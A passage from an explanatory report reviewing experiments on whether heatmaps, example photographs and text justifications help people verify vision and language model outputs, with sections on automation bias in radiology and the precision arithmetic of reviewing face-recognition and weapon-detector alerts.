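| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About a third of people missed an invented detail even though they had the picture and the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Missing steps were even harder to notice because no sentence in the text is wrong, which is also why misses are harder to check than false alarms. The researchers' wording may have contributed, because they asked about a "factual or logical error" and a reader could notice a gap without thinking of it as either. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

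Confident wording reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. A 60 per cent chance of reporting one would fall to about 48 per cent. The estimate includes cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the effect may be that confident wording made people less willing to report anything. Confident wording barely affected people's trust in the system or their agreement with its verdict, and the two were closely correlated. The verdicts were moral judgments, on which people have strong opinions. The effect could be weaker for a reviewer who only has to decide whether an object is a gun.

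How confident a system sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right, because tone differs between companies' models. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failed cases examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent.

### Treating an explanation as a lead

These results count against trusting an explanation without checking it, but a reviewer can investigate its claims. Words can express things that no heatmap can, such as a count, a comparison with last year's scan or the absence of a trigger guard. At Kenwood, a red patch over Taki Allen's hand would have been consistent with every theory about the alert. If the software had instead attributed the alert to the glint of the foil, investigators could have tested that theory by dulling the foil in the frame and running the software again.

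*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this kind of test. The software extracts the visual details that an explanation relies on, edits them in the picture and checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. Tests on 120 examples found substantial gaps between the models' explanations and what affected their answers. A failed test also helps an investigator by ruling out a cause given in the explanation. Passing the test supports the explanation but does not prove it, because an edit that removes the foil's glint may also change its colours.

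A chain of reasoning can also be checked one step at a time. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separated the steps that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, and used other models to compare each description with the picture. Rewriting only the steps that failed made the reasoning more faithful to the picture without lowering accuracy. A person with the picture can also check whether the descriptions are true, but this doesn't show whether the system's answer depended on them.

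Follow-up questions have a similar use. A reviewer who doubts a report of a gun can ask the system what the other hand is holding, or which way the barrel points, and compare the replies with the picture. Each reply is a new output and may be wrong, but an error about something plainly visible is a reason to doubt the original report.

An explanation can also reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Someone reading the models' reasons for classifying birds would soon have noticed how often they mentioned the water. But they could have read thousands of explanations about blond hair without learning that gender affected the answers. Finding that out required sorting the photographs by hair colour and gender and comparing the error rates, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did.

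## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

A reviewer normally has only one picture, the system's answer and at most an aid, such as a heatmap or a few example photographs. Dozens of experiments since 2016 have tested whether such aids help people. The results look contradictory at first, largely because the researchers gave people very different tasks.

### Measures that come apart

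Many of the experiments measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output for an image *x* and *h*(*x*) is the person's prediction, then

simulatability = P(*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

over images that the person has not seen before. The truth plays no part in this. Someone who predicts that a model will call a husky a wolf scores a point, although the model is wrong.

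Other experiments show people an output and ask whether it is correct, as a reviewer would have to decide. The important measures are the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of incorrect outputs that they reject. Researchers also ask people to choose the better of two models, as an engineer or a buyer might. Many researchers only ask people how much they trust a system, which doesn't test whether their judgments are correct.

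A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, even with the same heatmaps. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) showed people a photograph of a bird and four Grad-CAM heatmaps, one for each of four possible species, without naming the species. When the model was wrong, the heatmaps helped people identify the species it had chosen (53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing) but barely helped them identify the true species (26.4 per cent).

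Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and divided their tasks into those about the model and those about the image. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm, with many studies reporting more than one of these for different conditions. Heatmaps helped more often with tasks about the model, mostly when the model was wrong, but they helped with tasks about the image only when the model was right. The evidence for heatmaps is therefore worst for reviewers trying to catch errors, because their task is about the image and the model is wrong.

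### Predicting what a model will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect the cat or horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12. Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. Heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants with heatmaps mostly mentioned features a heatmap can mark, such as legs and ears, while the others mentioned the background and colours more often.

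Participants were right about 79.4 per cent of the photographs that the network handled correctly, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. The last two figures are below the 50 per cent expected by chance, mostly because participants overestimated the network. They expected it to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right about only 6 of the 14 photographs. Random guesses that predicted success 67.3 per cent of the time would have been right about 67 per cent of the network's successes and 33 per cent of its failures. Participants did better than this on both, so they had some idea of which photographs the network would get wrong.

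The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for the errors, 49.2 per cent for false alarms and 43.8 per cent for misses, apparently for the people who saw heatmaps. If so, the heatmaps helped people predict the network's errors but not its successes, which they predicted about 79 per cent of the time with or without heatmaps. That would fit Müller's pattern. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of output, partly because it included no photographs in which the network had correctly found no cat or horse.

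Heatmaps helped more in a larger experiment that used them to teach people about a model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) collected data from 1,150 people recruited online and kept the data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied 15 images with the model's outputs, in batches of five, and after each batch they predicted the output for seven new images. Some saw a heatmap with each training image, but nobody saw one during the tests, because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anything about the model. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests, for two of the six kinds of heatmap and for people who saw none. Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image, regardless of the model.

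| Shown during training | Wolf or husky | Leaves of two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The wolf network had learned to use background features such as snow, and half of its outputs in the experiment were wrong. When a heatmap highlights snow, anybody can name that cue and look for it in the next picture. The leaf network used details, such as veins and edges, that laypeople would not have thought to compare. Heatmaps helped in both cases, but the gain from Grad-CAM was statistically significant only for the wolves, and the gain from plain gradients only for the leaves.

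No heatmap helped people with the two fox species, which the network often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the two species highlighted parts that look alike. Someone who learns that the network responds to the ears still doesn't know whether it responds to their width, tips or colour. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked in each task, and found that the heatmaps were less useful when the parts were more similar. The usual deletion test of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

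These two successes fit Müller's finding that the evidence that heatmaps help is most consistent in tasks where people look for a model's bias. Interviews with professional developers support this finding, but the developers tended to stop searching once they found one apparent problem in a few examples.

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which label a whole image. A detector also draws a box, so a heatmap may add less. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested 68 people with a widely used detector, YOLOv5s, on pictures of driving scenes. The participants clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find and on anything they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. They also judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output. Then they studied a set of pictures with the detector's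 hits, misses and false alarms marked in different colours, half of them with heatmaps as well, and repeated both tasks on new pictures.

Afterwards, people were better at predicting false alarms and judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle. They improved about equally with and without heatmaps. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people already looked at the parts of the vehicles that mattered to the detector. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss. Qi and colleagues point out that current heatmaps typically highlight nothing for an object the detector missed. People also stopped assuming that the detector performed as they did, but their expectations of its performance became no more accurate.

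### Choosing a model and trusting it

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, recruited 43 people with machine learning experience and gave them two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One, trained on badly labelled data, actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then said which model a company should deploy in various settings and which was more likely to be right about particular images. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output.

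Besides two ordinary kinds of heatmap, the researchers tried an artificial one, the "oracle", designed to reveal the right answer. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated which model was right. People who had the oracle maps throughout still chose correctly only 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for people without heatmaps. Neither this difference nor any other in the study was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was the lower score, 48.9 per cent, of people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps during both the examples and the test.

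With about six people in each condition, the study could have detected only very large effects, so it is weak evidence that heatmaps don't help. The participants' written comments suggest that heatmaps might do harm by making simple rules harder to notice. In the blurring task, the model's output never changed for an image in which it had detected nothing. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this rule, but only about one in eight of those with ordinary heatmaps did. Another person in the ordinary heatmap group thought the model was looking for "streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

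Müller also describes two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which people said whether they would recommend a model for sale. People who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model, but they didn't reject it outright. When the fault was something other than a shortcut, such as wrong labels in the training data, they tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge the model by its answers. This is often sensible for an engineer, because repeated wrong answers are better evidence of a bad model than repeated odd heatmaps.

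How people feel about a heatmap is a poor guide to whether it helps them. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of such photographs a classifier would get right, then said which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. They also rated their trust and satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored the heatmaps with seven mathematical metrics.

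| | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong predictions | Best on how many metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 |

People trusted all three methods about equally, with average trust in the heatmaps and in the classifier differing by no more than about a tenth of a point between the groups. A company choosing by customer satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer any of them, but mathematical metrics would have led it to pick guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network. On several metrics, heatmaps that scored better even helped people less. For example, with Grad-CAM and LIME, people made worse estimates from heatmaps that stayed steadier when the picture changed slightly.

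Grad-CAM had a small advantage in this experiment. There was no group without heatmaps, so the results do not show whether people who were wrong 37 per cent of the time would have done worse with the photographs alone.

In HIVE, too, people's preferences had little to do with their performance. Participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate than one with them, with the highest figure for risky uses such as driving. Yet the explanations had helped them much less than they thought in the task they had just done. They rated their own understanding lower after learning their scores.

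### Judging whether an answer is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a reviewer's work, in which people accepted or rejected a model's label. The experiment tested 320 laypeople, half on everyday ImageNet categories and half on dog breeds. Everybody saw the picture, the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, made either by Grad-CAM or by extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the label's score. Others saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted class that were most similar to the picture, as measured by the network's internal numbers.

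A third of the pictures had a correct label, a third had a wrong one, and the rest were adversarial examples, so their labels were wrong too.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct verdicts, everyday categories | Correct verdicts, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
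| Three most similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected them all would have scored about 67 per cent. Every group in the dog experiment scored lower.

In practice most of the labels would be right, so Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what each group would have scored on unaltered pictures in their usual proportions. For everyday categories, a program that accepts any label above a set confidence would be right 80.8 per cent of the time, and people with only the confidence score 84.8 per cent. People with heatmaps would score 6 to 8 points higher than the program. This includes people whose heatmaps were made without any information about the classifier, so people can't have gained much from learning how the classifier worked. The people who saw those heatmaps rejected more labels than the others did, which by itself catches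 more errors.

Similar photographs helped people by letting them compare the picture with real examples of the predicted class. In one case the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The heatmap covered the bird, as it would have for either label, but the three similar photographs showed real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. Everyone in the experiment had already seen three random photographs of the predicted class before each question, so the gain came from seeing better-chosen ones. The effect might have been larger in a comparison with people who had seen no photographs of the class.

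The same aid did harm when the classifier mistook one breed of dog for another in the altered pictures. The similar photographs showed a dog that laypeople could not tell from the one in the picture, and people took the resemblance as confirmation that the classifier was right. But on unaltered dog pictures in their usual proportions, people with similar photographs scored 82.9 per cent, higher than any other group and than the program alone, which scored 81.1 per cent.

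Eleven machine learning researchers also did the everyday task. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68 per cent, a difference of two or three pictures out of 30. The groups were too small to show which aid is better, but there is no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works made it more useful.

Kim and colleagues ran 19 smaller studies for HIVE, with 50 people in each. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three models designed to make their reasoning visible. One of these, ProtoPNet, matches parts of a bird with parts of birds from its training photographs. In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4 per cent of the right answers about birds and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, the figures were 73.2 and 53.6 per cent.

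Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes people believe whatever it accompanies. They may be right, but their experiment can't show it because it had no comparison group that saw no explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden to stop people relying on what they already knew. People may instead lean towards "yes" when they can't tell.

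Whatever the cause, it is possible to work out what such a reviewer is worth. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones. The reviewer's verdicts are then correct with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Somebody who accepted every answer without looking would be correct with probability *p*. Looking is better only if

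*p* < *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*)

In HIVE, participants shown Grad-CAM explanations for bird pictures accepted 72.4 per cent of the model's correct predictions and rejected 32.8 per cent of its incorrect ones. At those rates, a reviewer does better than someone who accepts every prediction only if the model is right less than 54 per cent of the time. For the other combinations of explanation and pictures in HIVE, this limit is between 51 and 63 per cent. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer with Grad-CAM would be right only 68 per cent of the time.

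### Fok and Weld's argument about verification

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered a general reason for such disappointing results in a 2023 review, which Müller summarises. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and a model together make better decisions than either would alone only if the people can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps them to do this only if it lets them verify the answer.
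3. Most explanations don't let people verify the answer.
4. Therefore most explanations don't improve joint decisions.

The formula above supports the first step. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong answers equally often does not improve the accuracy of a model that is right more than half the time.

The second step is nearly right but too strong. It explains the results with similar photographs very well, because the photographs helped with the bee-eater, where people could use them to check the label, and did harm with breeds that people could not tell apart. It also explains a chess result that Müller reports. A heatmap that marked the pieces that mattered to a program's move helped experienced players choose good moves, while two other kinds marked too many squares or too few and made the players worse. A strong player who knows which pieces to look at can work out whether a move is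 sound.

But an explanation can also help by showing that an answer has no good support. Suppose a network reports a disease that the doctor can't see in the scan, and a faithful heatmap is centred on a label in the corner. The doctor still can't verify whether the patient is ill, but has learned to give the report little weight. The people who learned that the wolf network responded to snow were in a similar position, except that they could also check its answers themselves, since they could recognise a husky. This exception to Fok and Weld's rule is probably narrow, because it needs a cue that is both visible and obviously unsound. The heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues tested in new hospitals hardly ever separated right reports from wrong ones.

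Explanations can also improve decisions by teaching people. In two studies that Müller describes, novices learned to distinguish similar categories using images with heatmaps that showed them where to look. They later classified new images more accurately than people who had trained without the heatmaps. The test did not involve verifying a model's answers. This is more a gap in Fok and Weld's argument than a refutation of it, because people who have learned to recognise the categories can verify a model's next answer for themselves.

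Their third step is a claim about how often explanations fail, and their own review provides little evidence for it on images because, according to Müller, it included only two or three studies of image classification. Müller's much larger collection supports the same conclusion for heatmaps. However, whether an explanation lets someone verify an answer depends on the person and the picture as well as the type of explanation. For example, a breeder of setters might well have been able to verify the answer using the photographs that misled laypeople.

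Checking an answer also has to be easier than doing the task unaided. Most people can recognise a bee-eater, or at least see that it isn't a lorikeet, without a heatmap. A mark on the picture saves more work when the target is hard to find. Müller cites a long line of research on visual inspection in which correct highlights consistently helped people find targets. Wrong highlights made people report targets that weren't there, and people who relied on the highlights overlooked targets that weren't highlighted. A box around a gun therefore meets Fok and Weld's condition for the claim that a gun is present, but not for the claim that there are no others.

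### Measuring verifiability directly

If verification is what counts, researchers could measure it instead of trust or simulatability. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to do this for language models that answer questions in text. A rater first judges an answer without the model's justification. Then a rater judges it with the justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was right, and calculate the share of correct second judgments in each group. Their measure is the plain average:

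*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

Weighting the groups equally prevents a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, such a rater is 90 per cent accurate, but scores 1 in the two groups with right answers and 0 in the two with wrong ones, so *v* is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

On this measure, models that were more accurate usually had less verifiable justifications. Further training greatly improved two small models' accuracy but not the verifiability of their justifications. For one of them, a stage of training on people's preferences made wrong answers to school arithmetic problems harder to catch, perhaps because it made the justifications for them more fluent. Rewording justifications, or making their tone match the model's confidence, didn't help. New information did help, whether it came from comparing several attempts at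 the same problem or from checking facts against an outside source.

Zhu and colleagues used other language models as the raters for nearly all of this work. They compared these raters with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6 per cent of the answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. Each condition had 152 judgments, so the difference is only four judgments and could easily be due to chance.

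The study included no images, but its main finding fits the results with pictures. A heatmap only rearranges what the model has already computed, while a photograph of a real lorikeet adds an example that a person labelled. The measure *v* would also suit vision systems if people judged each image both with and without the aid. HIVE lacks judgments made without an explanation, so *v* cannot be calculated from it. Averaging *a* and *r* still gives its right and wrong answers equal weight, and yields 53 per cent for Grad-CAM on birds and 60 per cent for ProtoPNet, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

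### What laboratory tasks leave out

The most obvious difference between these experiments and a reviewer's job is that the experiments contain a higher proportion of errors. The model was wrong about half of the foxes, 8 of the 14 cats and horses, and two thirds of the pictures in the experiment with similar photographs. Researchers include so many errors because an experiment with one error in a thousand would need an enormous number of pictures. But people who have just seen several errors are probably more alert than people who haven't seen one for a month. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results afterwards to adjust for the proportion of errors, but reweighting doesn't correct for this difference in alertness.

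A gun detector has the opposite problem, because nearly all of its alerts are false. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right almost every time, but would also cancel the alert for a real gun. The percentage of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of performance in this job, because it counts missing a real gun and calling the police needlessly as one error each. Participants in a laboratory experiment have little reason to care about the difference. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for a session of five to eight minutes, and Alqaraawi and colleagues added 50 pence for each correct prediction. In either study, a participant who accepted a wrong answer lost at most 50 pence.

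Müller found that only about 15 per cent of the studies measured how long people took, and that heatmaps sometimes slowed people down or overloaded them. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Experiments without a time limit can't show whether an aid that raises accuracy by a few points would still do so at that speed. It might not help at all, or it might help more if it took reviewers straight to the right part of the frame.

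Most of the participants were also beginners. At least 62 per cent of the studies that Müller reviewed used laypeople, and under 9 per cent used experts in the kind of image shown. Professionals know far more about what they are looking at, so they can verify answers that a layperson can't. But the beginners often had the advantage of learning the right answers during practice, while a reviewer who wrongly cancels an alert may never find out.

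Almost all of the experiments also start from something the model has reported. Qi and colleagues did ask about objects the detector had missed, but for that task they had already drawn a box around every vehicle, so participants only had to guess which ones the detector would overlook. Participants did search unmarked pictures for vehicles at the start of the experiment, but they had not yet seen any of the detector's results or heatmaps, so the search did not test whether explanations help people find what a detector has missed.

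## Professionals who review machine detections

Laypeople who judge a program's bird labels for a small fee have little relevant knowledge and little at stake. Radiologists and passport officers know more and have more at stake, but they also accept many wrong reports from machines. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

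### Bias, reliance and rare targets

Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always automation bias. Suppose a doctor is right about 75 per cent of scans, a program is right about 90 per cent, each answers only yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the program is right in

(0.90 × 0.25) / (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.75

of cases. A doctor with nothing else to go on should side with the program, and will then be wrong in a quarter of the disagreements. This becomes bias if the doctor gives the program more weight than its record deserves, or ignores something in the scan that should have settled the matter.

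Studies don't always distinguish doctors who trusted the AI from doctors who judged the image for themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* instead asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, about as many said they trusted it more than themselves, and the rest gave other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who merely feels surer has not checked the AI's suggestion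 in the way that one who looks again and finds an overlooked spot has.

People can also trust a machine too little. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

The rare-target effect is a separate problem. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for if it rarely appears, even when no machine is involved. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

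Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar difference with mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61 per cent of the women with cancer and 2 per cent of the others. The study's radiologists read the same images in a batch where half the women had cancer, and recalled 81 per cent of the women with cancer and 33 per cent of the others. Nobody had told them how common cancer was. The researchers think that the radiologists gradually realised it was common and began to flag images on weaker evidence.

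Automation bias and the rare-target effect can oppose or reinforce each other. Nearly all of a gun detector's alerts are false, so a reviewer who has cancelled hundreds of them may cancel a real one too, even though automation bias favors accepting it. But if a system is right 99 times in 100, its mistakes are the rare target, and both effects lead the reviewer to accept them.

### The arithmetic of a second look

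Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people the police want. The software recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people and raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 other faces. That makes 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so the precision, or the share of alerts that are true, is about 8 per cent. Precision is low despite the low false alarm rate because there are about 100,000 people who are not wanted for every person who is.

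A reviewer now compares each alert with the photograph on the watch list, keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones. The precision rises to

(0.95 × 9) / (0.95 × 9 + 0.20 × 100) ≈ 0.30

The reviewer has spared 80 people a police visit, but seven in ten of the people the police do visit are still the wrong ones. In general, a review multiplies the ratio of true to false alerts by the share of true alerts kept divided by the share of false alerts kept. Here that factor is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75.

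| Reviewer | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Rejects half of the false alerts | 8.55 | 50 | 15% |
| Rejects 80% of them | 8.55 | 20 | 30% |
| Rejects 99% of them | 8.55 | 1 | 90% |

The row for a reviewer who rejects only half is probably more realistic than it looks. A police force might get its figure of 80 per cent by testing reviewers on photographs of random strangers, many of whom differ in age, sex or build. Face search software instead turns each face into a list of numbers and reports the pairs whose lists are closest, so its false alerts are the strangers whose faces it scores as most similar.

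Searching a large database makes this worse. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 resembles a given person closely enough to fool a careful observer. A test with 1,000 random pairs would almost certainly include no such lookalike. A database of 10 million driving licence photographs would contain about 100 of them, and the software would place many of them near the top of its results. The software will return its closest matches even if the wanted person isn't in the database, unless the operator has set a minimum score.

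This argument depends on people and software finding the same faces similar. If software matched two photographs only because both had glare in the same place, a reviewer could reject the match at a glance. As software improves, it probably makes fewer mistakes of that kind, so the remaining false matches will be harder for people to reject.

### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

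| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By these figures, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62 per cent of the last 40 mammograms and the very experienced ones on about 71 per cent. The supposed AI was right on 70 per cent of them, so even the most experienced group did barely better than someone who copied every suggestion.

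Some of this reliance was reasonable. After ten right answers in a row, a standard rule for estimating a success rate gives 11/12, or 92 per cent, so a radiologist who trusted the system that much was drawing a fair conclusion from misleading evidence. The radiologists also read no mammograms without suggestions, so the table doesn't show how many of their errors they would have made alone. But even 92 per cent accuracy doesn't justify overriding clear signs in the image. The very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the inexperienced ones did, so the images evidently contained evidence that many of the others missed or discounted.

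A second mammography study tracked radiologists' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to mark a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. So at least some of them missed cancers because they never gathered the evidence, having no mark to prompt them to look there, rather than because they weighed their own evidence against the AI's and decided wrongly.

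Experience seems to protect doctors from false AI alerts more when they know of a harmless explanation for what the AI has marked. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a normal variation in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Nine readers are too few to measure the effect of experience well, but the result fits the idea that reviewers reject an alert more easily when they can say what the object is. For example, a specialist can recognise a harmless widening where an artery branches. A radiologist rating suspicion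 on a scale such as BI-RADS often has no such definite alternative.

### Explanations of a biased model

Doctors who can't tell whether an answer is right might still reject it if an explanation shows that the model used a bad cue. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps as explanations.

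Without AI, participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model. Even this gain could be due to chance, because the data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

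The biases were ones a heatmap can expose. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and whose heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is in the lungs, so highlighted bones should have been a warning. The experiments with laypeople suggested that heatmaps help most when the model's cue is visible and plainly unsound, as when a wolf detector responds to snow. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in nearly that situation, and the heatmaps hardly helped.

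One possible reason is that the participants were not radiologists and saw only three cases from a biased model. Someone who has never used heatmaps may not know whether colour on the collarbone is a sign of a bad model or normal for a heatmap. The laypeople who learned to spot the snow cue had practised on examples first. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

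Other kinds of explanation did no better in a 2022 online experiment. Each of 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the advice, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

| Explanation | Physicians correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
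|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray of the disease | 85.3% | 26.1% |

With boxes on the X-rays, the physicians were right about 75.5 per cent of the time over the eight cases, while the advice itself was right 75 per cent of the time. They also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The box marked something real that physicians could look at, but a physician who finds a cloudy patch in the box still has to decide what disease it indicates.

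The typical X-rays helped less than the similar photographs that let laypeople see that a bee-eater was not a lorikeet, probably because different lung diseases can look much alike, as dog breeds do to laypeople. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

### Where review worked

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a clear benefit from explanations. Radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with an AI's help, and some also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images judged correctly) was 83.8 per cent with heatmaps and 79.1 per cent without. Both groups identified 90.4 per cent of the diseased images, so the whole gain must have come from the healthy ones. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77 per cent of these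 with heatmaps and about 68 per cent without.

A heatmap may help mainly by showing where to check. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted place and finds two ribs crossing can reject the AI's report of a lesion. The heatmaps didn't help anyone find more lesions.

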